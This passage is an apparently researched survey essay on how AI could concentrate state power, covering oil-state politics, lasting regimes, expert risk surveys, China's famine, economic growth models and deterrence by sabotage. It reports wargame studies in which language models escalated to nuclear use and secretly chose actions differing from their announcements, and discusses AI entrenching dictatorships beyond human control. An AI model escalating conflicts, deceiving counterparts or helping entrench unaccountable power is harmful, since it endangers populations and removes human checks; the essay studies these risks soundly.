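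The argument about revenue is that a government has less incentive to avoid repression when it relies less on taxes on labour. Suppose, for example, that harsh repression makes people work 20 percent less. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on labour would lose 16 percent of its income. One that gets only 10 percent from labour would lose 2 percent, and might accept that loss.

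Oil states offer something close to a test of this view. Political scientists call a country that lives on oil or similar income a rentier state, and the supposed damage to its politics and economy the resource curse. Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this might reflect other lasting differences between countries. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to produce or preserve dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

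If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a good deal who collects the money from AI. A state that owned its AI systems would resemble an oil exporter after nationalisation, but one that taxed private AI companies would still depend on those companies, and Hadshar expects it to cater mostly to them. Norway's experience suggests that timing matters too, since strong institutions may survive the money if they exist before it arrives.

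The Gulf monarchies fit the theory less well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, and the rulers need little tax from their own citizens. Those citizens have few political rights, but their governments provide for them generously. The rulers evidently still want their loyalty, whether from fear of unrest, family ties or a sense of obligation. Oil wealth hasn't removed the fear of unrest, but AI might, so the Gulf example probably understates how far a government could free itself from its people. The example also shows that people can lose political power without losing their income.

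*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* as one of a family of scenarios that assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because people who were losing their jobs could still vote and strike for much of that time, and they might use both to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion. This is plausible if a few firms gain a great deal and voters hardly notice, but less so if unemployment makes AI the main issue in every election.

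### Whether such a regime could last

No government rules even a fifth of humanity, so even a total dictatorship in one country would leave most people outside its rule. But if nobody could ever remove it, it would have unlimited time to expand, and its own people would have no prospect of recovery.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this possibility before the current wave of AI. In a summary for the website Econlib, Caplan (2005) notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to move toward a market economy. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) attributes much of this to succession. The founders' heirs believed less strongly in the cause, and richer and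 freer countries abroad gave them reasons to doubt it.

A totalitarian government of the whole world, like Bostrom's bad singleton, would have no such countries to worry about. On Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his own estimate of a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, but his adjustments to the figure are more informative than the figure itself. He lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He therefore warns that people who want a world government to protect humanity from catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse.

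*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the question to AI. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. An AI system can run indefinitely, which avoids the changes of course that come when leaders die and others succeed them. It can also check a stored record of the founders' values against the original, whereas human officials slowly reinterpret what their founders wanted. AI police and soldiers built to share the regime's goals would have no reason to join a popular revolt. The paper claims that such lasting institutions are feasible, not that they are likely. Its central case is an institution that most of the world's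 economic and military powers have agreed to set up, which is much stronger than one ambitious state.

Copying errors are the easiest weakness to fix over such long periods. Suppose that a regime keeps three copies of its founding values, that each has a one in a thousand chance of corruption in any year, and that the system repairs a damaged copy from the other two. The repair fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year. The probability of that is about 3 × (1/1000)², or three in a million, so it would happen about once in 330,000 years on average. With seven copies, at least four would have to fail in the same year, and the average wait would be about 29 billion years.

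The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but an enemy or a shared design flaw could easily make many fail at once. It also covers only storage. A regime could drift even if its texts stayed the same, just as courts read old constitutions in new ways. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a regime could also store an AI system that understood what the founders meant, so that later generations could consult it unchanged. It is hard to know whether such a system would judge sensibly about a world that the founders never imagined.

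Splits within the elite are a more serious objection. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. If a leader no longer needed generals and ministers, the most common way for dictators to fall would disappear. But he would probably be weakest while he was replacing them. The generals who helped to automate the army would know that they were making themselves dispensable, and they would have good reason to stop while they still commanded troops. Engineers would also have to maintain the AI systems until AI could do that too, and they could change whom the systems obey.

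AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to require this, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials now provide. It would work better against a crude seizure of power, such as an order to surround parliament, than against a leader who first changes the law or appoints friendly judges, because his orders would then be lawful. The coup report also acknowledges that it isn't obvious what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law requires.

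Foreign rivals are the main protection in Caplan's figures, and they do make a lasting world dictatorship much less likely. It is less clear how well they would protect people inside a single country. Repression usually slows a country's progress, but it would do so less if AI did the inventing, as Carvalho imagines. Competition could even make matters worse, since Kulveit and colleagues expect it to push every state toward automation. Almost 6 billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to Hadshar. If AI made those governments as hard to overthrow as Amodei fears, most of humanity would live under lasting autocracy even though no state had conquered another. Many governments would be responsible, so this would be a weaker case of one state affecting all of humanity.

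People who take lock-in seriously also disagree about how strong the argument for it is. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names it as one of the weakest points in his own case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it lacks an in-depth technical report. His claim, however, was that societies could stay stable for billions of years. A dictatorship would need far less technology to last two centuries, and by then no one alive would remember anything else.

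### How experts rate the danger

The broadest survey of opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They gave power centralisation a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5 over the next five years, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 percent) if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at 11 percent with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes.

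The category behind these numbers covers any concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, as well as unequal distribution of the benefits. It is broader than a state that no longer needs its people, so an expert worried about a handful of rich companies would also have given it a high rating.

The threshold for a catastrophe is also much lower than an effect on all of humanity. A million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, would qualify, as would a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The scale for political harm is more demanding and includes "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", but nobody knows which kind of harm each expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues add that their panel was made up of specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a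 proven record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also note that 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with clear precedents, such as cybercrime.

Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance that AI will cause at least 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, by 2030. That threshold is much closer to a species-level standard, but a death count would miss a dictatorship that kept everyone alive.

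## The view that the main danger is error or war on a vast scale

In the first two views, the leaders get what they want, and other people suffer for it. In the third, a government is more likely to cause disaster by mistake. It acts on a false picture of the world, and its AI agents carry out the mistake faster and in more places at once than officials could. The government may mean well, and it could be a democracy, although people who hold this view usually worry more about dictatorships, where few dare to correct the leader.

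### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James Scott studied failures of this kind in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), including Soviet collective farms and the planned villages into which Tanzania moved millions of peasants. He argued that the worst of them occur only when four conditions combine. The state simplifies society to make it easier to record and manage, for example with standard measures and land registers. Its leaders are confident that science entitles them to redesign how people live, an ideology Scott calls high modernism. They can impose the design by force, and civil society is too weak to resist.

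Scott illustrates simplification with German forestry. Foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and sell. The first crop did very well, but later plantings grew poorly because the foresters had removed things the forest needed but their tables did not record.

AI most clearly strengthens the third condition, since agents don't have to be willing to carry out an order. It probably strengthens the fourth wherever the state uses it to watch its opponents, though citizens' groups can use AI too. It doesn't create an ideology, but a leader who trusts a system that outperforms his experts may see little reason to ask the villagers. AI could strengthen or weaken the first condition. Old bureaucracies used crude categories partly because clerks could only read so much. Agents could read every complaint from every village, so a state with AI might need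 to simplify less.

### How fixed quotas starved the better farmland

China's famine of 1959–61, which killed about one percent of humanity, met all four conditions. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, trace a large part of it to how the state used information. They estimate that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. People needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child growth. For a general shortage to explain the deaths, the state would have had to take 73 percent of that harvest, three to four times the reported rate, so people must have starved in some places while other places had enough.

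Meng and colleagues studied 19 provinces that held 77 percent of China's population. In ordinary years, they found no clear relation between grain production and death rates. In the famine years, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates, with a one standard deviation increase in production associated with a death rate about half a standard deviation higher.

Officials had exaggerated harvests during those years, so the three economists didn't rely on the reported figures. They estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and grain output in more normal years. They also counted survivors by year of birth in the 1990 census. Across 511 counties, those with good growing conditions tended to have unusually few survivors born around the famine, which fits the pattern in the provinces.

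Their explanation is the grain quota. The government set each region's quota in advance, as the expected harvest minus a ration for the people who lived there. The food left after collection was therefore

food left = actual harvest − quota = ration − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

and every ton by which the harvest fell short came out of the ration. Productive regions had more to lose, so the same percentage fall left them with a larger shortfall.

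Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets quotas that would, on average, give everyone 134 tons:

| Tons | Quota | Normal harvest | Food left | Bad harvest | Food left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 106 | 250 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| Region B | 29 | 170 | 141 | 136 | 107 |
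| City | receives 134 | 0 | 134 | 0 | 134 |

In the bad year, the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, but the most productive region starves.

They estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. They call the calculation crude, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to be explained by other causes, such as the political zeal of provincial leaders.

AI could have helped with part of this. The government often needed more than a year to establish the size of a harvest, so it based quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier. Satellites and software can now estimate a crop before it is harvested. But the leadership also rejected warnings. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, months before that autumn's collection, and the government had recently purged many of the statisticians who might have supported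 him. Mao and his followers refused to believe reports of poor harvests, and they would have rejected faster reports too.

The rigid quotas also served to give local leaders less reason to lie about harvests, because the quotas didn't depend on their reports. Leaders understated harvests to keep grain and overstated them to win promotion. An AI system that adjusted quotas to local reports would give them more reason to lie again, unless it had its own way to measure the crop.

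### Can the centre know enough?

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an early draft of the famine study, calls the study "a very good applied study of Mises and Hayek". Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek were Austrian economists who argued that central planning could not work. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which boat will sail half empty, and a farmer knows which field floods. No one person has all of this knowledge, and statistics leave out the details that matter. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users save tin, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

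Some writers reply that technology has changed this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn central control of information from a weakness of dictatorships, as it was in the twentieth century, into a strength. Phones, payment records and sensors now capture much of what Hayek's shipper knew, and AI can process it in one place. This is a good answer to Hayek's point about the volume of information, but it is less convincing about knowledge that people have never put into words, or that they would hide from a government that might use it against them. A planner who abolished markets would also lose prices, which are some of the best data available.

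The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a different objection in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Autocrats already struggle to get honest information because frightened subordinates tell them what they want to hear. If officials train AI on data shaped by their own assumptions and fears, it can repeat the ruler's errors and make them seem objective. The three also expect AI to harm democracies, mainly by worsening political divisions.

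Suppose that one person in a hundred is a dissident in each of two provinces. The ruler distrusts the first province, so his police question 9,000 people there and 1,000 in the second. They arrest 90 dissidents in the first and 10 in the second. An AI system that learns only from the number of arrests will rate the first province nine times as dangerous and send nine tenths of the police there again. The next year's arrests will seem to confirm the rating, although dissidents are equally common in both provinces. A competent analyst would notice the mistake by dividing arrests by the number of people questioned, but she may not report it if the ruler has punished others for contradicting him.

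Farrell and his co-authors' argument therefore depends less on how good the AI is than on whether anyone can safely challenge it. Democracies also act on false beliefs, as the United States did about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Their press and opposition parties make such mistakes easier to expose, though in that case they exposed the mistake only after the invasion.

### From national error to war

Most deaths from a bad grain policy occur in the country that adopted it, but a state's mistakes with nuclear or biological weapons could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision. Several governments could start a nuclear war without AI, so the question is whether AI makes one more likely.

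In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an AI race between the United States and China would affect all of humanity. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership, is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

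They also expect states to misjudge one another's strength. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and the available tests of it are often wrong. A cyberattack might also have crippled one side's forces without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win. States may also fear that a rival's AI will soon find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers they rely on for retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome states' countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear alone could make a government quick to fire.

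AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might help monitor arms agreements and might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. So far, this debate relies mostly on reasoning and a few Cold War precedents.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have run experiments on the narrower question of what current language models choose when they play national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In a small share of turns, a simulated accident replaced a side's choice with a more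 violent one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

Each model played one side in twelve games and both sides in a thirteenth. Payne reports how often each reached four levels of escalation:

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
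| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a slightly less severe choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 played very differently under deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight when the scenario set a final turn. The median of its highest moves rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. This is weak evidence about compressed decision times, because the models knew that a loss would soon be final but didn't have less time to think. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the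 deadline from that of the plot.

The game's rules account for some of the violence. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model could win with a massive nuclear strike. The figures for the use of tactical nuclear weapons may also be too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons, so a side that had only made the threat could be counted as having used them.

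A different design gave much lower rates. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend one action in each of 151 scenarios. They put real countries in the leading role, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, and it also recommended no escalation most often.

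In Payne's tournament, 95 percent of games crossed his threshold for nuclear use. The two experiments used different models, but much of the gap in results probably comes from the task. A player who must beat an opponent over many turns has more reason to escalate than an adviser who answers once and has nothing to win. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a real government would use nuclear weapons.

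Real decisions also involve people. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. A real leader answers to generals, allies and voters and expects to live with the result. Neither experiment ran the same test with human players. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

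The experiments are better evidence about AI advice than about war. Seven of the eight models in the benchmark recommended nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Three recommended them more often when the question included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. An official could inadvertently change the advice by how he described the crisis.

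### Many advisers, one model

A government that puts copies of one model in its foreign ministry, army and intelligence service may not get three independent opinions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when institutions share models, though they argue this without measuring it. If five advisers are each wrong one time in ten, a majority of them will be wrong about once in 117 decisions when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they always make the same errors.

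Copies of current models fall somewhere in between. All five runs in the benchmark agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, so officials who asked several copies would often see them disagree. The test made disagreement more likely by shuffling the order of the options and using a setting that makes answers vary. Asking many copies cancels random variation, but it can't remove a consistent error, such as a tendency to mistake a rival's military exercise for an attack.

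Buying from several companies might help, depending on the subject. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs and found that 27 of the 28 pairs differed on escalation by more than chance would explain. No pair differed by that much on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, but that test had only 25 scenarios and two possible answers, so it could easily have missed small differences. Such questions also have no agreed right answer, so nobody can tell from the benchmark whether models that agree share good judgement or the same mistake.

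Rival governments could also end up taking advice from the same AI model. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn and finished in seven, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne ran only one such game for each model, and these two games used different scenarios, so the scenario may explain the difference as much as the model does.

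## The view that change will be slow and power will spread

The conquests, coups and blunders described in the first three views all require AI to be in use throughout armies, ministries or factories. Sceptics of rapid change accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but they doubt that institutions can adopt it nearly as fast. They therefore expect rivals, courts and voters to have decades to respond.

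The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" is their word for technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, which brings the products into people's work. As adoption spreads, firms often have to reorganise and legislatures have to change the law. Different factors limit the speed of each process, so a sudden advance in methods may have little immediate effect on the economy.

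Electricity shows how long the last process can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took a lot of trial and error.

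### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

There are good reasons for this caution. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

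AI also develops more slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement about AI's future to whether AI can advance inside a laboratory or needs feedback from real use. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback from real use. If laboratory work is enough, a state with a large data centre could get far ahead while the rest of its society stayed the same. Otherwise it would have to wait, as other states would, for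 its hospitals, factories and military units to learn from using AI.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an AI that greatly improved its own design could not remove many of these limits, because they lie outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve this kind of self-improvement, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025.

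### How the United States overtook Britain

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that in past industrial revolutions, the country that gained most was the one that most widely spread a general-purpose technology (one with uses across the whole economy). Doing so depended more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. Ding therefore disputes the common belief that countries rise by inventing or dominating the newest industries.

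One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy. Germany had the most advanced chemical industry. Its companies ran their own research laboratories and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, while American dye-makers were few and small. If leadership in a new industry decided which country rose, Germany should have replaced Britain, not the United States.

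Ding credits the American lead in machine tools. These were lathes and milling machines that cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. The US Army's armouries had helped develop the method for making guns, and manufacturers then used it for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. European engineers knew about these machines too, but American colleges and technical schools trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and American industry agreed on standards for things like screw threads, which made it easier for one firm to use what another had learned.

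It is hard to know how much of the United States' rise Ding's explanation accounts for, because there have been only a few industrial revolutions and the country also had abundant raw materials and a huge domestic market. Ding also applies the argument to AI and judges the United States better placed than China to spread the necessary skills, but he acknowledges that such forecasts are speculative.

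Ding's case is better evidence that change will be slow than that power will spread. The United States took generations to rise, but by 1950 it produced more than a quarter of world output. A state that adopted AI more thoroughly than its rivals for 40 years might also end up far ahead of them. Slow adoption gives rivals time to buy, copy or build the same tools, but they may not do so. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this. They think a company so powerful that its mistakes could bring down civilisation is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they recommend policies that keep AI decentralised.

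### Ten tasks, nine of them instant

Suppose a government office needs ten hours to approve a bridge, one hour for each of ten steps, and AI learns to do nine of the steps instantly. The last step, an engineer's visit to the site, still takes an hour. The office now works ten times as fast, but it can't get any faster until someone speeds up the visit.

Economists call tasks like these complements, because doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. They call the slow tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links.

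The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the effect on a whole economy. If machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, output doesn't grow at all, because the remaining tasks limit everything. As σ approaches 1, the gain becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. The table gives the factor by which output would grow in their two examples, and in a third where machines take over nine tenths of the economy:

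| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tenths of everything | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At the main value of σ, which measures how substitutable tasks are, perfect AI for all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But the result depends heavily on σ, especially once machines do most of the work, and nobody can observe σ for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

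The result also depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. A third of spending now pays people for cognitive work, and in the formula those people stay idle after AI replaces them. The remaining human jobs account for another third of spending, so if the displaced workers moved into those jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in them would double. With σ at 0.3, the gain would then rise from 19 percent to about 48 percent. Office workers can't all quickly become electricians or nurses, so the true figure for the first few years would probably fall between the two.

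Jones and Tonetti then simulate growth over time in a model where automation helps people produce ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. In this version, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97 percent of them. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and the model gives infinite income before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

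Under the slower of these forecasts, one country would have little chance of outgrowing the rest of the world. If a state with a quarter of world output got the whole 13 percent gain by 2060 while everyone else stayed on the old trend, its share would rise to about 27 percent. The faster forecast is closer to the world Davidson describes, where a lead in output helps a country extend that lead. Which forecast is more accurate depends on how quickly AI can take over the last human tasks, including physical ones.

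The data behind the simulation are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the tool reported twice as much automation as happened, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They mark the paper as preliminary.

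In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that its effect on growth will be modest in the medium term.

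Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was lower still, with AI raising productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could carry out software tasks that take people many hours, so it is best read as a forecast for a weaker technology than today's AI.

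### What has happened in firms

Since then, measured capability has risen very fast. By METR's measure, the software tasks that AI can complete at least tripled in length between the White House's chart and May 2026. If institutions could absorb AI as quickly as it improves, large effects on business should have begun to appear.

Many more companies are using AI, but few can show what they have gained from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. These figures are managers' own accounts. A firm may also spend money on reorganisation for years before its profits rise, as the factory owners did with electricity, so the flat figure doesn't show whether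 AI will eventually raise profits.

In a US Census Bureau survey of a much wider range of firms, the share that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. It may happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster once early users have worked out what to do with them. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or writes an occasional email.

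The difference between having AI and relying on it is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They cite a survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In their reply to critics, they noted that nearly a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. These figures are now old. Agents that can work alone for hours may also change what such figures measure, because hours of human use are a poor guide to how much work an agent does unattended.

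The clearest sign of weak links comes from programming, where AI is strongest. In September 2026, the MIT Sloan School reported research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If the steps follow one another, as in the bridge example, these numbers are consistent with writing code being a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest going no faster. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find someone who wants it. AI may soon take over the checking, but it can't give users more hours to try new software.

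### Can a state order adoption?

A government, unlike a company, can order every ministry to use AI, relax the liability rules that make hospitals cautious, or exempt its army from them. Regulators and courts set many of the limits on how fast AI spreads in safety-critical work, and a ruler who controls both could remove those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. Their argument is therefore weakest for armies and police, the parts of a state that could do most to conquer a neighbour or suppress an opposition.

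Governments have sometimes transformed industries quickly by order. The American government stopped the production of civilian cars in early 1942 and switched the industry to weapons. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941, and by 1944 the plant was producing about one bomber an hour. That was far faster than electricity spread through industry, and a government that believed its survival depended on AI might act with similar urgency. But even with wartime powers, enormous budgets and an existing aircraft design, Willow Run took about three years to reach that rate.

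An order to use AI also can't make a tool accurate or replace old equipment. If a health ministry had forced every hospital to use Epic's tool, more hospitals would have missed cases of sepsis. A federal agency runs air traffic control in the United States, so private firms' refusal to obey can't explain its old equipment. Officials can also satisfy an order to use AI by having it write memos that nobody needs, much as Chinese officials in 1959 satisfied their superiors by reporting harvests that didn't exist. A leader who removes safety rules will get AI into use sooner, but more of the state will depend on it by the time he discovers its faults.

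A state might not need broad adoption, though. It could concentrate its use of AI in a few agencies. This would be a poor way to grow faster than other economies, but it might be enough for a campaign of espionage or sabotage, where weak links help the attacker. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. He gives the example of someone who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

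Suppose a country's payments depend on ten separate systems, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of breaking into each. Its chance of breaking into at least one is just under 10 percent. If better AI raises the attacker's chance to 10 percent per system, its chance of breaking into at least one rises to 65 percent. This could happen even while the attacker's economy grows at 2 percent a year.

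## The view that rival states will prevent dominance, or that democracies should lead

A large AI project needs electricity, cooling, many chips, loyal staff and software that nobody has tampered with, and a foreign government could attack any of these. Some strategists therefore doubt that any state would get to use a decisive lead, because its rivals would see the lead coming and sabotage the project first. Others expect some country to lead regardless, and want it to be a democracy. These two views are hard to reconcile, since rivals might want to sabotage a democracy's project too.

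### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of the first answer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear powers from attacking each other.

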